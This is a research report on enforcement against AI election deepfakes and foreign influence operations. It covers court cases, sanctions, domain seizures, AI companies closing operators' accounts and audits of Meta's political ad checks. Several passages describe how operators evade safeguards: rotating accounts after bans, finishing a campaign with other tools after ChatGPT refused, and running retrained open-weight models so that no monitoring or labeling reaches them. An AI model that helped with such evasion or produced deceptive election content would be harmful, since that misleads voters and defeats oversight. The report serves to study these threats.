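Kramer did not contest the fine but has refused to pay it. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that he could refuse because the FCC cannot collect its own fines. The Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case anew to a jury, and until it wins, the debt carries no interest or penalty for nonpayment. The Supreme Court upheld this system 8–1 in June 2026, reasoning that the FCC's orders are not binding. The Department has until September 2029 to sue Kramer and does not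 appear to have done so yet. It previously sued a Montana man, Scott Rhodes, to collect a $9.9 million fine for 4,959 spoofed calls.

In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of eleven felony counts of voter suppression and eleven misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In May 2024, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had announced one count of each kind for each of thirteen voters. New Hampshire had no deepfake law at the time, so prosecutors relied on crimes that legislators had written without AI in mind.

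Kramer admitted making the calls, so the defense argued mainly about what the statutes covered. The Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot. According to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, the defense argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll, so the voter suppression law didn't apply, and that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate. He also testified that he wanted to warn the public about AI and called the robocall "my one good deed this year". Jurors don't have to give reasons, so we can't tell which of these arguments persuaded them.

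The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call did better in a civil suit, partly because Kramer never responded. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found that his acquittal did not block the civil claims, because they required only a preponderance of the evidence. The magistrate judge recommended holding Kramer liable on all four counts, under the Voting Rights Act, a federal law on robocalls and two New Hampshire laws on political messages. Each voter was entitled to $2,500, which the judge tripled because the violation was willful, even though all three had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway.

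The final order, in November 2025, awarded the voters $22,500 in total and barred Kramer from similar schemes nationwide. He told reporters he would not pay the award either, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The ban probably constrains him most, because a court can punish someone who defies an injunction for contempt.

Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million in August 2024. American carriers must attach a digital signature to a call indicating how sure they are that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. The FCC had proposed a $2 million fine because Lingo vouched for the spoofed calls without properly checking its customer. Lingo also agreed to verify each customer's identity and line of business from independent records, and to give its highest level of assurance only to calls from numbers it had issued itself (Mintz, 2024). All three companies in the chain settled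 the civil suit as well.

Kramer could ignore the FCC because he needed nothing from it, but Lingo's business depends on other carriers accepting its calls, and the FCC had already threatened to let them refuse those calls. The most effective penalty therefore fell on a company that had neither written nor recorded the message. That penalty enforced a caller ID rule, so it would have applied equally if a human impressionist had recorded it.

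### Free-speech limits on bans

A law written specifically for deepfakes can also fail in court. California's AB 2839, signed in September 2024, prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive content about candidates, election officials or voting equipment. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some content, lasted until 60 days after the election. Anyone who received the content could sue, not just the candidate.

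Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged California's AB 2839 as soon as the governor signed it. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. Its companion law for platforms, AB 2655, was struck down on other grounds. Because AB 2839 restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that the law was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is such an interest. But the First Amendment protects many false statements, and he thought replies from the candidate, fact-checks and existing laws such as defamation would restrict less speech.

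AB 2839 allowed labeled parody, but the label's text had to be as large as the largest text in the video and stay on screen throughout. On Kohls's videos, the label would have filled the screen. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the defeat of the California and Hawaii laws to their failure to exempt satire. That is essentially right, although California's law did have an exemption that was too burdensome to use.

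Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, though no court has found it constitutional. The 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the period before an election with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the case went on. She reasoned that the law did not threaten Kohls, because it covers only deepfakes realistic enough to fool a reasonable person and his videos were labeled parodies, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The social media company X filed its own challenge that April. If somebody who wants to publish a realistic, unlabeled deepfake sued, the courts would have to decide whether the ban is constitutional, but few people want to bring that case.

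### What a disclosure rule has to do

Labels restrict speech less than bans do, but Montana's experience shows that they can also fail. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, sent flyers with photos of candidates that had been altered with AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an inquiry. The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, then sued.

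The commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge ruled on the law anyway. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge held in September 2026 that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as content and was not narrowly tailored. MediaPost describes the law as a disclaimer requirement for negative ads. That explains the finding of viewpoint discrimination, since a committee that used AI to make its own candidate look heroic would not have needed a label.

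Courts have upheld other election labels. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to uphold a federal rule requiring televised political ads to name whoever is responsible for them, in text that stays on screen for at least four seconds. A label for AI content probably has the best chance of being upheld if it is similarly short and applies to flattering and hostile content alike. It should also cover only depictions that a viewer could take for real, which would leave out most satire. The California, Hawaii and Montana rulings came from trial judges, so appeals courts could still set different limits.

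A foreign sponsor can benefit from these rulings even if it has no free-speech rights of its own. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the company in scenario B of the invented case probably could not have brought Kohls's lawsuit. But because Kohls won, California cannot enforce AB 2839 against that company. The Montana judge protected only the two plaintiffs, so the state can still enforce its law against everyone else. Narrow rulings like this would let states keep a rule for foreign deepfakes while they rewrite the part that burdens domestic satire.

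### The Federal Election Commission's answer

In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer group, petitioned the Federal Election Commission to declare that a deliberately deceptive deepfake of an opponent counts as "fraudulent misrepresentation", which federal election law forbids. The Commission refused in 2024 to write an AI rule. Instead, that September, it issued a short interpretation that applies the ban to a deepfake as it would to a forged letter. Sean Cooksey, then the chairman, had argued that the agency should wait for Congress and first study how campaigns use AI.

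The interpretation is reasonable but adds little, because the ban is narrow. One part forbids candidates and their agents to pose as acting for an opponent in a way that damages that opponent. The other forbids anyone to pose as a candidate or party to raise money. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the calls, and the message didn't ask for money, so it isn't clear that either part would have covered him. The first part also doesn't cover a super PAC acting independently or a sponsor abroad. The Commission could not have enforced either part during the 2026 midterms, because it had no quorum.

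A bill that Representative Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 would go further by requiring a label or an "AI" symbol on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates.

### How the state laws fared in the 2026 midterms

The laws have produced complaints, but very few known penalties. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reported in October that candidates were turning to lawyers over AI attack ads. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia demanded the removal of an unlabeled ad that showed him receiving beauty treatments. A lawyer's letter costs little and may persuade a broadcaster or a cautious campaign to pull an ad, but it does not establish that anybody broke the law.

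No one seems to keep a national count of complaints or fines under these laws, and the public record contains few if any findings that a person who made the content was liable. In Montana, the complaints ended with an injunction against the state. Some private settlements and small local fines have probably gone unreported, and a case over an October ad might not finish until 2027. But Texas has had its law since 2019, and a regularly enforced law should have produced some public record of enforcement by now.

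Unlabeled ads were common during the same period. By late October the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-made political ads backed by more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026). Republican candidates or groups sponsored 81% of the ads and Democrats 12%. Only 27% carried an AI disclaimer. The project regards its total as an undercount because AI use is hard to confirm. The sums are still small next to the more than $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

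The sponsors of the best-known ads were easy to identify. The unlabeled Ossoff ad came from the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican committee. Another committee, Front Line Action, reported spending over $92,000 against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. Its ad, which carried a label, showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that celebrated terrorism. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas also labeled its ad, but the label appeared 20 seconds in, so anyone who stopped watching before then would have missed it.

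As Langehennig warned about the September count, an unlabeled ad is not necessarily a violation. The low labeling rate therefore reflects gaps in the rules as well as weak enforcement.

### A study of 12,977 candidates

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, November 2026) tested whether campaigns use less AI where a state law applies. The researchers collected material from 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, and ran detectors on about 30,000 pieces of text and 105,000 images from campaign websites, emails and posts on X. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text and 6.1% of the images. The researchers also checked 505 flagged images by hand and found no disclosure of AI use.

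The image figures call for caution. The researchers used a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4-mini, as the detector and tested it on 340 images from an earlier study, which had labeled half of them as AI-made. The model agreed with the labels for 78.3% of the images. It missed AI in 16.5% of the sample and wrongly flagged 5.2%, which means it missed about a third of the AI images and flagged about 10% of the real ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag more images in a set of campaign photos with no AI images than the 6.1% it actually flagged. The true false-alarm rate on campaign photos must be lower, but many of the flagged images, including some of the 505, may have been ordinary photographs.

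The text detector, a commercial product called Pangram, has low false-alarm rates in independent tests, although it is less reliable on short posts.

The researchers scored each campaign's use of AI from 0 to 1. To estimate the laws' effect, they compared candidates in a state before and after its law took effect, adjusting for the national trend. The table shows the estimated change in a transformed version of that score, with negative numbers meaning less AI use.

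| Candidates | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal (144 candidates) | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the result for federal candidates is statistically significant, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show that the laws caused the difference. In a simpler comparison in the same study, states with laws had slightly more AI content.

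This is weak evidence that the laws have failed. Most of them restrict deceptive depictions, while the study counted any AI content, including a candidate biography that a chatbot had polished. It also left out video. If a law had stopped every deceptive deepfake in a state, these measurements might barely have changed. The study does show that campaigns have not responded to the laws by avoiding AI in general.

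### What this means for makers abroad

In the first section's invented figures, the maker in D had a 40% chance of a penalty once investigators had identified and could reach them. The record of actual makers suggests that 40% was too high. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty for the maker in D is $300 instead of $2,400, and the $1,500 fee becomes worth taking at home as well. The expected penalty for the maker in A falls from $40 to $5, and would rise only to $100 if A then agreed to extradite every suspect.

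The 5% is a guess, and a foreign operation might do worse in court than Kramer did, because its deepfake would be harder to defend as satire or as a warning about AI and an American jury would probably be less sympathetic. The domestic record still matters for foreign cases, because better cooperation between governments can only bring a deepfake's maker before the same courts under the same statutes. New Hampshire prosecutors had Kramer, his emails and his confession, and they lost on all 22 counts.

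## Sanctions, seized web domains and closed AI accounts

New Hampshire was able to bring Steve Kramer to court. A government that identifies a sponsor in Moscow rarely can, because the sponsor is another state and won't hand over its officers. Even without an arrest, the targeted government can freeze money and seize web domains, and AI companies can close the accounts an operation uses. These measures aim to cut the operation off from services it needs.

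Two Russian operations have faced these measures. Doppelganger publishes propaganda on websites made to look like news outlets, and the United States seized 32 of its web domains in September 2024. Storm-1516 makes fake videos, often of a supposed whistleblower who accuses a politician of a crime. On 31 December 2024 the United States sanctioned a Moscow organization that Britain has since linked to Storm-1516.

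### What a sanctions listing blocks

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the American sanctions list. Under an executive order from 2018, it can add foreigners who interfere in an American election without charging them or asking a court first. The consequences are broad, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*:

- Anyone in the United States who holds the listed person's property must freeze it and report it. This also applies to the property of companies that listed persons own by half or more.
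- Americans may not provide funds, goods or services to the listed person, or receive them.
- The ban covers transactions that pass through the United States, as most dollar transfers between foreign banks do.
- Foreigners may not cause Americans to break these rules, and foreign banks that deal with the listed person risk sanctions themselves.

The freeze may block no assets, since few Russian propagandists keep money in the United States. The ban on services probably matters more, because American companies sell so much of the world's web hosting, advertising and AI. The ban also exposes people within reach of U.S. prosecutors to serious criminal penalties. An American who knowingly works for a listed organization faces up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to five for failing to register under FARA.

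However, a sanctions listing only works against people and companies that can be identified. If country D sanctioned the company in B, the sponsor could cheaply replace it with a new one. The freeze would also cover the new company if the same listed person owned it, but a bank can't act until it knows who the owner is.

### How the United States seized Doppelganger's domains

Three Russian companies ran Doppelganger under the direction of President Putin's administration, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*. Some of their sites, such as washingtonpost.pm, imitated real newspapers, while others, such as Recent Reliable News, used invented brands. The operation drew readers with fake social media profiles, influencers and paid ads, and used AI to make some of the ads.

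Prosecutors based the seizure on sanctions, money laundering and trademark law. Two of the companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, were already under sanctions, so using American domain names for their benefit was illegal, and that made the payments for the websites money laundering. The imitation newspapers also infringed registered trademarks, which can be a crime. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any article was false or that AI had written it, so they avoided the free-speech problems that defeated California's deepfake law.

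The procedure for taking a domain is fairly simple:

1. An investigator swears an affidavit describing the crime and the domains' part in it. For Doppelganger this ran to 277 pages.
2. A judge issues a seizure warrant. In an earlier case about music piracy, the investigator argued that the domains would be subject to forfeiture if their owners were convicted, as TorrentFreak's *Piracy Domains Seized By US Because Verisign & GoDaddy Are American* describes. The owners do not have to be in the country, or even identified.
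3. The warrant goes to a registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as .com, or to a registrar, which sells individual names.
4. That company points the domain to a server controlled by the FBI, so visitors see a seizure notice.

A court ordered eight registries and registrars to redirect domains used by Doppelganger, according to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry. Identity Digital had to redirect eleven, Verisign and Namecheap six each, and GoDaddy three. The registrants' locations made no difference. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* found that eleven of the 32 domains had registrants listed in Iceland and ten in the United States.

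This is consistent with the *Lotus* rule, since the government used its power only on companies that were in its own territory or willing to comply. But few other countries can give orders to companies like these. If D were a small European state, it could seize domain names under its own country code and tell local internet providers to block the rest, but it would need American help to take over a .com address.

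### Replacements within a day

Seizing a domain takes a website's address but not its files, so the operator can buy a new address and connect it to the same files. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites, most of which were online within 24 hours. They kept their old names with new endings such as .cc and .so, and the operators registered some of them seconds apart. Similarly, after the United States seized 36 Iranian-linked websites in 2021, several came back within hours (Isenberg, 2021, *DOJ Seizes 36 Iranian-Linked Websites Associated with Disinformation*).

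DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, then counted the articles published daily on the twelve sites and found about the same rate before and after the seizure. Recent Reliable News alone had more than 31,000 pages by the end of September 2024, although this counts each translation separately and the site published in at least nine languages.

This is good evidence that the seizure did not slow those twelve sites down, but weaker evidence about Doppelganger as a whole, because the researchers could only count articles on sites that had come back. If the other 20 or so stayed offline, total output may have fallen. CircleID found another 384 domains that share registrant details with the seized ones. These might be a large reserve, or they might belong to unrelated customers of the same privacy service, who can also share those details.

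The replacements were within American reach. All but one used Namecheap, which had just had to give up six of the original domains, and Verisign also runs the .cc ending. Prosecutors could have asked for another warrant, and the evidence would have been easy to find, because the new sites used the same Google Analytics accounts as the old ones. But prosecutors could not seize domains as quickly as they could be replaced. A domain name usually costs well under $50 a year and takes minutes to register, while a warrant requires an investigator, a prosecutor and a judge.

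The sites may have had few readers before the seizure. DFRLab found no sign that their articles spread widely on social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. Nobody outside the operation seems to have measured how much traffic it lost because of the seizure.

### The Center for Geopolitical Expertise

On 31 December 2024, the United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization founded by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed the center's staff to work on the 2024 American election. The staff used generative AI to write false stories and spread them over a network of at least 100 websites, so that each site seemed to confirm the others.

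The center built its own server to run AI tools and store their output, because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its work. It did not rely on a commercial AI service. The GRU paid to build and maintain the server and helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed it. Some of the GRU's money also went to "a network of U.S.-based facilitators", and Korovin coordinated the payments.

The Treasury accused the center of manipulating a video about a vice-presidential candidate, probably the one in which a supposed former student accused Tim Walz of sexual assault. *The Washington Post* identified the likely propagandist behind that video as John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow. Leaked documents obtained by the *Post* indicated that Dougan had the center's support and reported directly to Korovin, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian and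 Iranian entities for interfering in presidential election*.

The sanctions came eight weeks after the election, so they could not have protected it. They could still have affected the facilitators, the only people in this arrangement whom American police could arrest. The Treasury did not name the facilitators, and no public prosecution appears to have followed. Any who knew who was paying could have been charged under section 951, like the Americans in the Yeshitela case. If they continued after the listing, they would also have been violating sanctions.

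### Storm-1516 since the sanctions

When the sanctions were announced, GZERO Media asked whether the center's network was the same as Storm-1516, which Microsoft and researchers at Clemson University had been tracking. Britain sanctioned the center in December 2025 and said that some of its senior members had been involved in Storm-1516. That month, the European Union also sanctioned Dougan, freezing any assets he had there, barring him from entry and prohibiting anyone in the Union from funding him.

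Storm-1516 remained active throughout this period. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, counted 77 of its operations between August 2023 and March 2025. The German government later accused the group of trying to influence the February 2025 federal election, held less than eight weeks after the American sanctions, with fake videos about leading candidates and ballot tampering. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that the group has also been accused of interfering in elections in France and in Hungary, which voted in April 2026. Its French target in July 2026 was Édouard Philippe, a presidential candidate.

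The group had been "remarkably quiet" in the United States before October 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. The group had told nearly the same story about Walz.

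A second video, styled as a newscast, targeted Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. It used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former Brown intern, who said the claims it attributed to her were "completely made up". According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), deepfake expert Hany Farid considered the Talarico video likely AI-generated and called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

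The attribution is good but not certain. Darren Linvill of Clemson University relied partly on the videos' resemblance to earlier ones, which an imitator could copy. He also found that accounts sharing the new videos had shared previous Storm-1516 material, which is harder to fake. Research companies reached the same conclusion. The evidence does not establish that the center or Dougan made these videos. X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts.

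### Views that were bought and views that were not

Matryoshka, a different Russian network, posted far more videos before the midterms. In September 2026 it began publishing deepfakes of celebrities under the logos of real news organizations. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described 16 of them, in which the fake celebrities called Democrats criminals and pedophiles and told viewers not to vote for them. A Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reported that the network impersonated Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, among others, and that scores of other clips made false claims about Democratic candidates.

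Bloomberg found that bots had inflated the view counts of some of these posts, making them appear very popular. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts. A post that real people are watching tends to gain views more gradually and collect some reactions.

The operators may hope that a high view count will make the post look credible or lead X to recommend it. They may also want to impress whoever pays them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a separate case in which an Istanbul technology company was selling a political manipulation system for Malaysia. The system's dashboard let the user choose how many fake views each account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister.

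The Talarico video seems to have spread more widely. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, and Meduza reports over 1.3 million for one post. Given Bloomberg's findings, those view counts alone are not convincing evidence of its reach. But copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, and the candidate's campaign felt it had to respond.

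The claim also reached people who had never seen the video. Almost 24 hours after it appeared, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI summaries in Google's search results all repeated the accusation when users asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a shortage of reliable information in the first hours after a new claim. Removing the original post does not prevent this, because a chatbot can pick up the claim from copies and from articles that discuss it.

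An agency that ranked operations by view count would probably spend most of its effort on Matryoshka. These two cases suggest it should give more weight to shares by established accounts, pickup by news outlets and repetition by chatbots.

### What AI companies detect and close

AI companies can sometimes act earlier than a government or a social media platform, because they may see an operation while its staff are still planning it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed. Anthropic described nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several more, with much of the activity dating from 2025. OpenAI later published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), about two groups of accounts, likely from China, that joined American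 arguments about AI, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about a fake Russian research institute.

The companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means the content stayed within one community on one platform. The table shows six of the cases.

| Operation | Closed by | Evidence of who ran it | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
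| Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X | OpenAI | Generated text matched posts on Rybar's own channels | Top of category 3 |
| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank | OpenAI | Prompts in Russian from accounts originating in Russia | Low category 3 |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Anthropic | Users named their employers; documents carried official branding | Category 3 |
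| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | All the sites shared one hosting setup | Category 2 |
| Malaysian election platform run by an Istanbul company | Anthropic | The operator's own documents and infrastructure | Category 2 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | A tip from outside researchers, then an internal review | Category 4 |

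Much of the evidence came from the users themselves. The Iranian operators used virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but they told Claude where they worked. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports about covert operations. Investigators can also search the public internet for text the model produced, and a match connects the private account to a public one. Language and working hours are much weaker evidence.

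The reports therefore overrepresent careless operators. Someone who asks for ten comments criticizing a tax policy, without saying who they are for, looks much like an ordinary copywriter. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are not typical. Outsiders can check the published posts and domain names but not the prompts, so they largely have to trust the companies' attributions. A court would need to see the underlying records.

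Closing an account does not necessarily end an operation. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic expects him to open more. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead with other tools.

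AI was often only a small part of the work. OpenAI's models wrote social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute but none of the articles on its website. Investigators sampled 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Closing an AI account used this way removes the promotion but leaves the institute intact. Publishing the findings may damage the institute more.

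### Models on the operator's own machines

The Chinese user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. OpenAI could not confirm how widely the Chinese teams used these models, and knew about that use only because the user had described it to ChatGPT.

A commercial AI company can detect misuse because each prompt passes through its servers, where automated systems can flag it and investigators can read it later. When an operator runs a downloaded model, the prompts never leave the operator's machine. The developer has no account to close and no way to withdraw the copy. The operator can also retrain the model not to refuse requests.

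This is also a problem for labeling rules. A person who controls the software can often switch off the machine-readable marking that the EU's AI Act requires, and EU inspectors couldn't reach a server in a Moscow apartment. The rule will work mainly for people who use commercial tools and don't try to evade it, though they may still be most of the people who make AI election content.

An operation that uses private models can still be detected. The *Post* learned about the center's work from leaked documents, and the Treasury knew who was helping to pay the rent. But such detection depends on spies and leaks, which few election authorities can call on. Everyone else will usually first see the content when it appears online.

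An operator with a private server still needs an audience, which AI companies' data suggest is harder to get. In the Rybar case, one prompt to ChatGPT produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The Chinese user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

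### Does continued activity mean that sanctions failed?

Storm-1516 made nearly the same video about Talarico in 2026 as it had about Walz in 2024, despite American, British and EU sanctions in between. The sanctions did not stop the group. The Treasury says their ultimate goal is to change behavior, and there is no public sign that they have done so.

Comparing the number of operations before and after sanctions can't show whether the sanctions reduced the group's activity. Suppose a group ran 40 operations in the year before sanctions and 40 in the year after. Without sanctions it might have run 40, or 60 if its budget was growing and AI was making videos cheaper. We can't observe which, and no similar Russian group escaped sanctions to serve as a comparison. Counting operations also gives a video that nobody watched the same weight as one that reached a million people.

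More favorable interpretations have the same problem. The group may have gone quiet in the United States because sanctions frightened off its American helpers, or because the next federal election was almost two years away and its staff were busy in Germany, Hungary and France. The second explanation seems more likely, since the group returned two weeks before the midterms.

Sanctions may also have made the work more expensive, because staff who cannot easily buy foreign services need intermediaries, false names and their own equipment. The Treasury said the center used its own AI server because hosting companies would have blocked its activity. The Treasury described the server in the same announcement that imposed the sanctions, so those sanctions can't have been the reason for it. Earlier sanctions on the GRU and Dugin may have contributed, as may the companies' own rules.

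We also don't know how much harm there was to prevent. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. If most of these videos persuade almost nobody, an attempt to suppress them all that takes a lot of work would be a poor use of investigators' time, but an easy measure might be worthwhile even if it stopped only one in ten.

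Better evidence would have to come from inside the operations. Budgets and internal messages from before and after a sanctions listing could show whether prices rose, suppliers refused to work or staff left. Investigators sometimes obtain such records, as in the Doppelganger case, where the affidavit included the operators' meeting notes and project proposals. DFRLab's count of daily articles is the closest to a proper test so far, because the seizure was sudden and the researchers could compare the same sites before and after it. DFRLab found no slowdown on the sites that returned. Nobody appears to have published a similar before-and-after count for sanctions or closed AI accounts.

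## How platforms check who pays for political ads

An influence operation without followers can reach voters by buying ads. To buy them, it has to open an account with a platform, pay, and say something about who it is. The platform can therefore question the buyer before any voter sees the ad, which election regulators can rarely do. The company in B could spend its $40,000 only by getting past the platform's questions or avoiding them.

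Facebook's checks are the best documented. Its owner, Meta, introduced most of them in 2018, after foreign buyers placed political ads in the names of American people and organizations in 2016. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues, 2021) describes this episode. Meta applied the checks in the EU until October 2025, when it stopped selling political ads there.

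### The checks and how a sponsor gets past them

The advertiser first has to declare that an ad is political. Meta's definition includes candidates, parties and elections, as well as social issues such as immigration, health and the economy. *No Embargo In Sight*, a 2024 audit by Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin for the research group AI Forensics, calls the reliance on self-declaration a "critical loophole", because an advertiser who doesn't declare an ad avoids the stricter rules for declared political ads. A foreign sponsor can therefore avoid those rules without using a shell company.

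An advertiser who does declare a political ad must prove their identity and may show the ad only in the country where they live. The freelancer in A could not advertise in D under their own name, but a local agency could because its documents are genuine. Meta checks whoever runs the account, but it does not see the sponsor's payment to the agency.

The ad then carries a "paid for by" line. If a shell company bought the ad, this line can be accurate without showing voters who is behind the company, as when a super PAC's filings named W Spann LLC.

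Meta also enters the ad in its public Ad Library, with the advertiser's name and figures on its audience. The library is the biggest risk for a shell company, because reporters can look up an unfamiliar name, as they did with super PAC donors. But the library shows these details only if someone has classified the ad as political. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) found that during Brazil's 2018 election, some advertisers included the disclaimer required by Brazilian law but did not declare their ads to Facebook, so the library left them out. An advertiser with something to hide could easily avoid the library in the same way.

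The last check is Meta's search for undeclared political ads. Meta reviews most ads within 24 hours and may review them again while they are running. A shell company does little to hide an ad from a search based on the ad's content, but a sponsor with several intermediaries can place a rejected ad again through another one.

### Early audits of Facebook

When platforms search for undeclared political ads, they miss some and also block ads that aren't political. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes a 2018 test in which researchers bought ads that had nothing to do with elections to see whether platforms would block them. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238, and nine of the ten were about parks or parades.

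*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) measured both kinds of mistake on a much larger scale. Its data included 4.2 million political ads and 29.6 million others, from about 215,000 advertisers around the time of the 2020 US election. For every 100 ads that Facebook detected as political, it missed about 161, according to the figures in WXPR (2021). In the United States, 55% of the ads it detected as political were not. One of these came from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*.

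Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States during this period, and more than 70,000 ran anyway. The audit is too old to show how well Meta's software works now, but it was an early sign that a platform has to find political ads to enforce a ban, just as it does to enforce a labeling rule.

The AI Forensics audit covered the EU in early 2024. The researchers labeled about 3,000 ads by hand and used them to train a language model to recognize political ads as Meta defines them. They ran the model on 30 million ads from 16 countries. They estimated that advertisers had not declared 66% of the political ads, and that Meta had caught fewer than 5% of those. Meta caught 22.8% in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, and 3.9% in Hungary. About 60% of the undeclared ads that Meta flagged did not seem to be political.

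The 66% figure depends heavily on the model. If the model wrongly flagged even 1% of 30 million ads, it would make 300,000 mistakes, most of which would count as undeclared political ads. A simpler test in the same audit is more convincing. The researchers found 293 undeclared ads in France that named President Macron, and Meta had caught only 16.3% of them.

Bouchaud and colleagues also looked for groups of near-identical ads and found 3,826 pro-Russian ads aimed at France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. Meta had classed fewer than 20% of them as political. The 3,826 ads had a combined reach of 38 million accounts, but this figure counts a person once for every ad they saw. CheckFirst's follow-up, *Unchecked Political Ads*, found another 275 in May 2024, shortly before the European Parliament election.

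### Ads from a sanctioned company

Many of these ads belonged to Doppelganger. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger, later showed how the ads were bought. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, compared the files with more than 8,000 Doppelganger ads that ran between August 2023 and October 2024. They used image-matching software that tolerates small changes, such as an added border, and found 76 of the agency's cartoons in 360 ads.

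The EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, and the United States did so in March 2024. Even so, two Facebook ads on 3 April 2024 carried cartoons that the agency's artists had drawn the day before. Together, the ads reached about 20,000 French accounts.

The agency used false identities rather than an elaborate chain of companies. Screenshots from 2022 show at least 170 fake accounts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to show who paid for any ad, political or not. But Meta relied on what advertisers typed in, and its ad library listed payers or beneficiaries such as ".", "Fake" and "ascfaqwscf". Doppelganger's operators used randomly generated names such as "Dr. Abbey Spencer IV".

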